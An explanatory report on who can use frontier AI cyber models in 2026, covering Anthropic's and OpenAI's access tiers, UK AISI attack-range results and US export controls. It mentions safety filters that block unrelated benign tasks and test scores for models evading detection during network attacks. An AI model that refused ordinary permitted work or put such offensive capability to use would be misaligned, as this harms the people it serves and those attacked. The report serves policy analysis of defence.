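# Access to frontier AI cyber capabilities for governments and firms outside the leading developers

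## What can these AI models do, and why is access to them restricted?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of organisations that build or maintain important software, so that their security staff would have a head start on attackers. Anthropic reported in its announcement, *Project Glasswing*, that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

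Frontier cyber capability is the ability of the most advanced AI models to find, exploit and repair software flaws. In 2026 a few companies have the strongest such models, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are American, and both now give selected users the full model first, while the public gets a version with limits on security work. Much of the world runs the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment as the selected users, so a ministry in Nairobi or a hospital group in Lisbon has an interest in who gets these models and when, but little say in it.

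### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. For example, a programmer working on a web browser with hundreds of millions of users might forget to check the length of a piece of data before copying it into memory, which allows a malicious web page to run its author's commands through the browser. The flaw may stay in the code for years. While the browser's maker doesn't know about it and no fix exists, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to prepare. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, in this case the malicious page. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and many flaws let an attacker do nothing more than crash the program.

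Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first. She tells the browser's maker privately and withholds the details from the public until a repair is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The maker's engineers then write and publish a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The patch protects users only once it is installed. A browser on a home computer may update itself within days, while the same code in a hospital scanner can go unpatched for months. Anyone can also compare the old code with the new to see what changed, which can help them find the flaw. Once the patch is published, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but attackers can still exploit it on any machine without the patch.

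AI models now take part at several points along this path. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model tuned for security work, to a small set of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises OpenAI's published results. The model produced evidence and reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. It also reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system under most of the world's servers, and developed working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166 with the same set-up. The Firefox work is coordinated disclosure, much as a human researcher would do it. The Linux results matter more to those who are slow to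 install patches, because an attacker with such a model could turn a publicly known flaw into a usable exploit before they install the fix.

### Why a developer cannot easily allow defence and block attack

Attackers and defenders do mostly the same work. Both search for flaws and need to know whether those flaws are usable. Defenders often write exploits too, to show busy maintainers that a report deserves priority, and companies pay specialists to break into their own networks for the same reason. The work differs only at the end, when a defender reports the flaw instead of using it in an attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* accordingly presents a single model that finds exploitable vulnerabilities and develops fixes for them.

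A developer cannot remove a model's security skills without giving up much of its programming ability, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's strength in security as a direct result of its general ability with code. A model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find its flaws.

The developers have therefore trained the model to refuse some requests, added filters that check requests and answers, and monitored accounts. When Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the general public on 9 June 2026, it sold one underlying model as two products (The Hacker News, 2026). Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that pass flagged security requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, with those filters lifted, went only to vetted security teams and operators of critical infrastructure.

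A filter of this kind usually has little to work with beyond the text of a request, and a bank's own engineer and a thief could both type "Check this login page for weaknesses." Setting the filter strictly enough to stop the thief also gives the engineer a worse model. Anthropic chose a strict setting. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company accepted that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and put the share of sessions in which they triggered at under 5%. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported fewer false alarms but again a deliberately wide margin, so some benign work would still be blocked. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) pointed to a footnote in which Anthropic reported that the public version lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line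 work, because security filters triggered on tasks unrelated to security.

Anthropic has also tried to restrict access by type of task. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for vulnerabilities. This makes sense because the people who repair a program normally have its source code, but attackers can just as easily submit code that is public, such as that of Linux and Firefox.

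Filters judge requests badly, so developers can instead restrict access based on who is making the request. The developer checks who the user is and what they are responsible for, then relaxes the filters for that user. However, somebody has to decide who qualifies, and everyone who has not applied, or whom the developer has turned down, works with the weaker version.

### What the tests have found

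The best public evidence that these models are good at hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. AISI uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it must carry out a multi-step attack on an entire simulated network, from reconnaissance to full control.

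In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, its builders had deliberately included a way in, and nobody was defending it during the attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack weak systems once it had a foothold on the network, but declined to say whether it could attack strong ones.

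OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones, and AISI took this as a sign that the gains went beyond one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment. AISI had run out of ranges that no model could finish and built harder ones.

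The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the IT network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and a model has to find a way in that the builders did not plant. AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

| AISI's result from | Range | Model | Successful runs |
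|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

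GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor from a few months earlier. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) reports these figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* and adds that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

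Several features of the test made it easier for the models, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes them most fully. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice on a live network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after breaching the network perimeter. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test does not reveal how much further a model could have gone.

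AISI also ran the models with their safeguards switched off, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The scores therefore measure what the models can do, and a member of the public making the same requests in ChatGPT should get much less help. For questions about access, the scores without safeguards are more useful because they are closer to what a vetted user receives and to what a thief would have after stealing the model.

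Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, examined GPT-6 Astra separately and covered part of what AISI's range left out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with the older model's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. At least between these two models, the progress of 2026 has been much greater in breaking into networks than in staying hidden, which Zero Energy did not test. That is some reassurance for organisations with people watching their networks around the clock, but many smaller organisations have nobody doing this.

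The findings in these reports depend on what counts as "hardened". OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale, if it can either develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI puts both Astra models at this level, and AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the rating. Irregular's finding need not contradict this, because a network that follows good practice may count as hardened for AISI but not as "fully hardened" for Irregular. There is no common scale for comparing the two standards.

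Benchmarks with a fixed list of questions are weaker evidence. When Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic found no public test of exploit-writing hard enough to measure it. Academic researchers have since produced two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is the better guide to how the model would do with new vulnerabilities, because its training data may have included the old ones and published discussions of them.

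Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the technical documentation, judges Mythos 5.2 moderately more capable overall than its predecessor. AISI expects to test other developers' models but has not yet published a Zero Energy result for any Anthropic model, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking.

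The growth in AI cyber capability is clearer than the ranking of the models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this capability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At that pace, capability can double more than once during a six-month delay in getting a model.

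### Two delays, and who is waiting

Access delay is the time between a capability's first announcement or release and its availability to a given government or firm. It varies by organisation and by function. The first Glasswing partners had no delay in April 2026. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, then had to keep waiting for the security functions because the model's filters diverted security requests to a weaker model. By 1 September at the latest, 21 weeks after the April announcement, anyone could use a model of this class to search source code for flaws, though filters still restricted other security functions.

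Attacker delay is the time between when a developer first has a capability and when attackers have something comparable, whether they build it, steal it, download it or trick a public model into helping. It starts earlier than access delay because a developer has a model before announcing it. For example, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November, a week before OpenAI published the model's system card.

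The case for restricting access rests on the relation between these two delays. An outside organisation's head start over attackers is the attacker delay, minus its own access delay, minus the time the developer kept the model to itself before announcing it. Suppose a developer first has a model on day 0 and announces it on day 40, a foreign bank gets access on day 140, and attackers catch up on day 180. The bank then has 40 days to find its flaws, get patches written and install them. If that work takes 60 days, the bank spends 20 days exposed to attackers who are as well equipped as it is. If the bank gets access after day 180, it has no head start. A longer attacker delay helps everyone, but restrictions that lengthen it usually lengthen somebody's access delay too.

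Attackers do not seem to have made full use of such tools by late 2026. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned on 3 November of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, because flaws that organisations have tolerated for years "can now be discovered and exploited at a scale that was once unimaginable". Martin's (2026) *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers may still be lagging behind, or there may be break-ins that nobody has noticed yet. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged IT teams to install patches within hours, which suggests that the agency expects exploitation to rise.

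The outsiders, meaning everyone other than the leading developers and the US government, are a mixed group. Britain, a US ally, has an institute that tests models before release and with the safeguards off, but a few days of testing does not give Britain ongoing use of a model to defend hospitals and tax records. Most allied governments have no such institute. Non-allied governments, including China's and Russia's, also have banks and power grids to protect, but they run some of the hacking operations that Western security agencies fear most. Among firms, access depends heavily on size. Apple and JPMorganChase had Mythos Preview on the first day, though they develop neither Claude nor GPT. A regional bank or a maker of water pumps has the public version with its filters, any products its suppliers build on the stronger models, and patches from better-equipped companies.

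## How do the developers decide who gets access?

An organisation with access to Claude Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber uses the model through an account and does not receive a copy. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The organisation's staff send text to those servers, such as the source code of a payment system, and receive text back. They cannot run the model on their own machines, remove its remaining safeguards or keep using it after the developer closes the account.

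### What a customer agrees to

The conditions for access in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) include identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, which are formal statements that bind the customer. Anthropic has published its conditions in more detail. Under the current rules of its *Cyber Verification Program*, a customer may by default use the model only on its own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to work for clients needs a separate approval for each service it sells. Uses banned for all customers include extortion, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails.

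Anthropic also monitors what its customers do. Automated systems flag suspicious requests, people review the flags, and Anthropic requires customers to let it retain their data for this purpose. The retention period for Mythos 5 is 30 days, according to ustack.app's *Claude Mythos*, a software listing. This is awkward for a government. If a tax authority scans its own systems, the results amount to a list of ways to break into them, and under the default terms an American company can see that list. Some organisations are exempt and use the models with no data retention. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an arrangement that would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud infrastructure they control, but it was not yet generally available in early December.

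Access can also end. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. During 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that access later resumed for a set of US organisations. Even customers in good standing lose access to a model when the developer retires it. OpenAI will retire the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model from May 2026, on 1 February 2027, and anyone still using it must move to another model by then.

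### Project Glasswing: choosing by the size of the damage

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing in April 2026 with eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States. They were three makers of operating systems and browsers (Microsoft, Apple and Google), the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations, bringing the first group to roughly 50. Participants could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

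Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* sets the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Input is what the customer sends, and output is what the model writes, including its reasoning. A million-line program might be around ten million tokens, so having the model read it once would cost about $250. A real search for vulnerabilities costs far more, because the model rereads the same passages many times and writes at length as it tests its ideas. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits to cover such bills, which would be $500,000 each if 200 organisations shared the full amount equally. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

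Booz Allen, an American consultancy with a large government business, was an early member. One of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in twelve days. Booz Allen estimates that without the model, a larger team would have needed several months.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a second group of about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, which added more members in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code other organisations depend on. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements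 before starting.

Anthropic justified its choice of members by the harm an attack could do. It wrote that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a small number of places, since repairing one flaw in a common operating system protects users in every country. But fewer than twenty countries have 100 million inhabitants, and the operator of Portugal's entire electricity grid would fall far short of that figure. The figure was not a strict threshold, since Anthropic applied it only to "most" members, but a national operator in a small country still had a weaker claim to access than the maker of a popular browser, and had to rely on the browser's maker to protect it indirectly.

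Organisations outside the group had no formal way to get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported on 9 June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that the company was still working on a programme to decide who would get its successor. Anthropic itself thought the group of about 200 it had admitted was much too small. In the June announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

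### The Cyber Verification Program: choosing by who is asking

Anthropic was already running a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, alongside Glasswing. It was free and open to applications, but Anthropic said in the summer that the first version covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. A penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their networks, could apply to have the filters loosened on those models but could not get Mythos.

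Anthropic brought the schemes together in two steps. On 21 August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, as announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Customers on its Enterprise plan could then benefit from the model without directing it freely. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that the user sees only certain outputs, such as the vulnerability or the suggested patch, and that a person must approve each fix. Someone who asked for help stealing data would get a refusal. Anthropic can therefore widen access with less investigation of each customer, because the product itself limits what a dishonest one could do.

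The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers. All three include the company's most capable models, initially Mythos 5.1 and since November also Mythos 5.2. The tiers differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Anthropic's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
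| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on networks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but now slower because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

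To get Defense Access, an individual shows a passport or similar document, and an organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. The organisation must also vouch for its own security. It needs multi-factor authentication (a login that takes more than a password) and must replace the keys its software uses to reach the model at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require a login method that a fake website cannot capture and will stop accepting long-lived keys. These rules protect Anthropic as much as the customer, because a thief who takes over a verified account also gets the loosened model.

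A red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. A company's own team must also prove that the company has a serious security programme, for instance by showing a recognised certificate or a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year. A government team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. None of these requirements depends on nationality, but other parts of the assessment do.

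The version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* in force in October set out why an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm who the applicant is, what it does and who its customers are. It also considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the capability to another use or compels the applicant to hand over its access. An honest bank could therefore fail because of the powers its government holds over it. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. This could affect governments that house their civilian cyber defence inside an intelligence service. Britain's NCSC, for example, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Anthropic gives no weights or thresholds for these factors, so applicants cannot work out their chances in advance.

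Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation in depth for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models. Organisations that Anthropic passed over in April and June must go through the review, though most don't need this tier. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. An applicant that qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while the rest of the review continues. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

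Approved customers cannot always use Mythos immediately. On other companies' clouds, it becomes available about five business days after approval. Amazon's Bedrock service cannot yet pass safety flags to human reviewers, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations exempt from data retention. On 30 November Anthropic added a separate Amazon region for US government work, on infrastructure run by US citizens. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes that region as the first where approved customers can use Mythos on data subject to ITAR, the American export rules for military technology.

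Anthropic also helps those who would struggle to use a model even if they had one. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that provides engineers, models and threat research to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport. It also began offering open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models. Finding flaws was no longer enough. Some Glasswing members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but Anthropic conceded in October that the reduction in risk was still insufficient, because people have to check, report and repair what the model finds.

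### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI first looked at who the user was. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described Trusted Access for Cyber on 7 May, two weeks after the release of GPT-5.5. OpenAI vetted people and organisations that did defensive security work, and its filters then blocked fewer of their requests. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant logins. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on systems were already phishing-resistant.

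OpenAI offered three levels of access. Everyone had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had a version of the same model with looser filters, which OpenAI recommended for most security teams. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for tasks such as penetration testing. OpenAI trained this third version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

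OpenAI illustrated the levels with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When asked to write an exploit, the standard model refused and offered to help check whether a system ran the affected version. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but declined to use the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking live targets and used it to break into a local test service. The request did not prove that the user owned the address. At the most permissive level, OpenAI depends on judging the customer correctly beforehand and noticing misuse afterwards.

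In June OpenAI extended the scheme to security vendors. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test. Under the new Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, vendors could put GPT-5.5 with trusted access into products and services for their customers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reported. By August the partners included Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, KPMG, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Cloudflare. A manufacturer in Turin can therefore hire a consultancy that has the model, but it buys only the consultancy's work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access does not pass from the partner to the customer. The manufacturer avoids the vetting, but the consultancy decides how soon to do the job and what to charge.

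Anthropic followed more cautiously. In October it accepted applications only for managed services, in which the vendor's staff operate the model and the client gets finished work. By early December it also considered defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet allow products that let customers type instructions to the model.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised its access levels into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models without the usual external filters, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for security work. Blue models keep the refusals that OpenAI trained into them, which widens the difference between the tiers. OpenAI measured the effect with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login.

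- GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public had it, completed 1.5% of them.
- GPT-5.6 Sol on Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older restricted model, completed 57.3%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber on Daybreak Red completed 95.0%.

OpenAI reserves requests of this kind for Red, so Blue's low score is little evidence of how useful it is for reviewing code or investigating a break-in. The score does show that having access to Blue is very different from having access to Red. If a government had only Blue, the model would still refuse almost everything a professional attacker might try against that government, which would need Red to rehearse such an attack on its own systems.

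OpenAI's newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, is harder to get than either tier. When it came out in November, only a small group of Red customers received it, and OpenAI said the others would follow over the coming weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). So at launch, an organisation needed both Red approval and separate approval for the model. OpenAI also trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set, which matters more when a customer can ask the model to attack real systems. At the same time, OpenAI was widening early tests of GPT-6 Astra for defensive work through Blue.

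### Google, and Microsoft's part

Google later introduced a similar arrangement, the Fairwind Program, which it announced on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) presents it as a limited program for governments and trusted partners. *What is Google's Fairwind Program?* (GadgetBond, 2026) lists its first tools as Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a lightweight model, and CodeMender, which repairs flaws.

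A month later Google put its frontier models into the programme. It launched Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October by giving selected defenders a version without security filters. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that developers, companies and consumers would get the model later. Google did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon on 29 October. Kovacs (2026) noted in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that only vetted defenders could use it for now. The programme explicitly includes governments among its intended users, whereas Glasswing began with companies and software foundations.

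Microsoft received access as a founding member of Glasswing, and its Foundry cloud is one of the places where approved customers can use Claude. A customer that already keeps its systems in a large American cloud may find access easier to set up, but it still needs the developer's approval.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI differ

In the spring, OpenAI offered access faster and more openly than Anthropic. Within weeks of GPT-5.5's release, security teams could apply to use it with looser filters. It was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, so a team that Anthropic had not chosen for Glasswing could seek access to a rival model of similar strength. Anthropic took eight weeks to admit its second Glasswing group and 26 weeks, from 7 April to 6 October, to accept open applications for a Mythos-class model.

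By November the positions had partly reversed. Anthropic's programme covered its newest model, and individuals could apply for the lowest tier, with Anthropic aiming to answer within two days. OpenAI held GPT-6 Cyber back even from most of its approved Red customers. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic's lowest tier does not allow users to develop exploits, the main purpose of GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews are running late. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. OpenAI charges $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber.

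Anthropic's and OpenAI's criteria have become more similar. Glasswing selected organisations by how many people a successful attack on them would harm. Both companies now ask mainly who the applicant is, whether its work is authorised and how well it guards its accounts. This change helps a small hospital with competent staff, which can meet the requirements for Defense Access even though an attack on it could never affect 100 million people. It disadvantages an important organisation with poor security. Anthropic has been more explicit than OpenAI about how the applicant's legal environment and the US government's part in the highest tier, both of which matter to foreign applicants, bear on access.

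Both companies still decide for themselves who gets access, and both charge for it. Axios pointed out in June that selective access lets them keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers while making money from those capabilities. The two aims are often compatible, since a large security vendor is a good customer and also protects many others. They are harder to reconcile for a water company with three IT staff and a small budget, which may need the help more than the vendor does.

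### Promote, manage or deny

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for the general strategy of shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A 2025 framework divides the strategy into three approaches. Under "promote access", the developer spreads a lower-risk capability as widely as it can, with subsidies if necessary. Under "manage access", it gives more powerful functions to users after checking them, usually in tiers. Under "deny by default", it gives the capability only to a select few, under close supervision, because misuse could do severe damage. The approaches range from least to most restrictive, and a developer can use several at once for the same model.

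| Programme | Who gets the model | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's free scans for open-source projects | Any open-source project that joins, but only as scan results | Promote access |
| Defense Access and Red Team Access | Applicants who pass Anthropic's checks | Manage access |
| Daybreak Blue and Red | Applicants who pass OpenAI's checks | Manage access |
| Project Glasswing, April to October | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Deny by default |
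| Specialized Access | Organisations reviewed with the US government | Deny by default |
| GPT-6 Cyber at launch | A small group of Red customers | Deny by default |
| Fairwind, for Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Defenders whom Google has vetted | Between manage and deny |

Anthropic moved most of its users from the strictest approach to the middle one in six months, even as the models grew stronger. Under the framework, limits should tighten as capability rises, but a developer can relax them when it has better controls. Anthropic now has identity checks and separate tiers that it lacked in April. Competition may also have played a part, because OpenAI was already taking applications.

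The same framework sorts defenders by how much depends on them and how well they can use and protect a powerful model. Keystone defenders, such as the makers of operating systems and security products, score high on both. Nearly all of Glasswing's launch partners are of this type. Another group, which includes independent researchers and small security firms, has less critical systems of its own but improves the security of others. Both developers now accept applications from this group.

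Critical organisations with weak security, such as many water utilities, schools and hospitals, are the hardest to serve. They have few people who could act on a model's findings, and they may lack the secure logins and device controls that Anthropic and OpenAI require. Lowering these requirements would help them but would risk letting thieves use the model through their accounts. So far, both companies have tried to reach them through vendors that operate the model on their behalf, and Anthropic has also used on-site engineers. Whether a vendor has spare capacity may matter more for these organisations than whether a developer approves them.

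## How much control does the US government have over foreign access?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own customers, but both are American companies, and the US government can overrule them. It did so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days. Otherwise it has relied mostly on requests and voluntary arrangements.

The government has two tools, and it used both within two weeks. An executive order sets out a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their models before release. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before supplying a product to foreigners, and companies that don't comply risk criminal penalties.

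### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up a test and a framework, but an executive order does not by itself bind private companies.

The classified test measures the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order does not define the term. A developer that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask the government.

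A developer that takes part in the framework gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get the model ahead of everyone else. The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not say whether a trusted partner can be foreign. Another part directs the Department of Homeland Security to help certain organisations get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These are federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of essential services, including rural hospitals and small banks. The list does not include allied governments or foreign companies.

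The 30 days can also delay foreign defenders even if nobody refuses them access. During that period, only the developer and the US government can use the model, while attackers continue to work on their own tools. The delay is small if the government's review runs alongside the developer's own testing, but if it starts afterwards, everyone else loses up to 30 days of their head start on attackers.

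Developers keep the final say over release under the order. It rules out any mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models, and the law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who decline to participate could still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal security resources.

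The order also preserves federal agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

### Export controls and the "deemed export"

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. It can also tell a single company privately that certain transactions now need a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China.

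An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in Seattle shows the design of a controlled component to an Indian engineer it employs on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India, called a "deemed export", because she could take the knowledge home. The rule does not apply when the person receiving the information is a US citizen or permanent resident.

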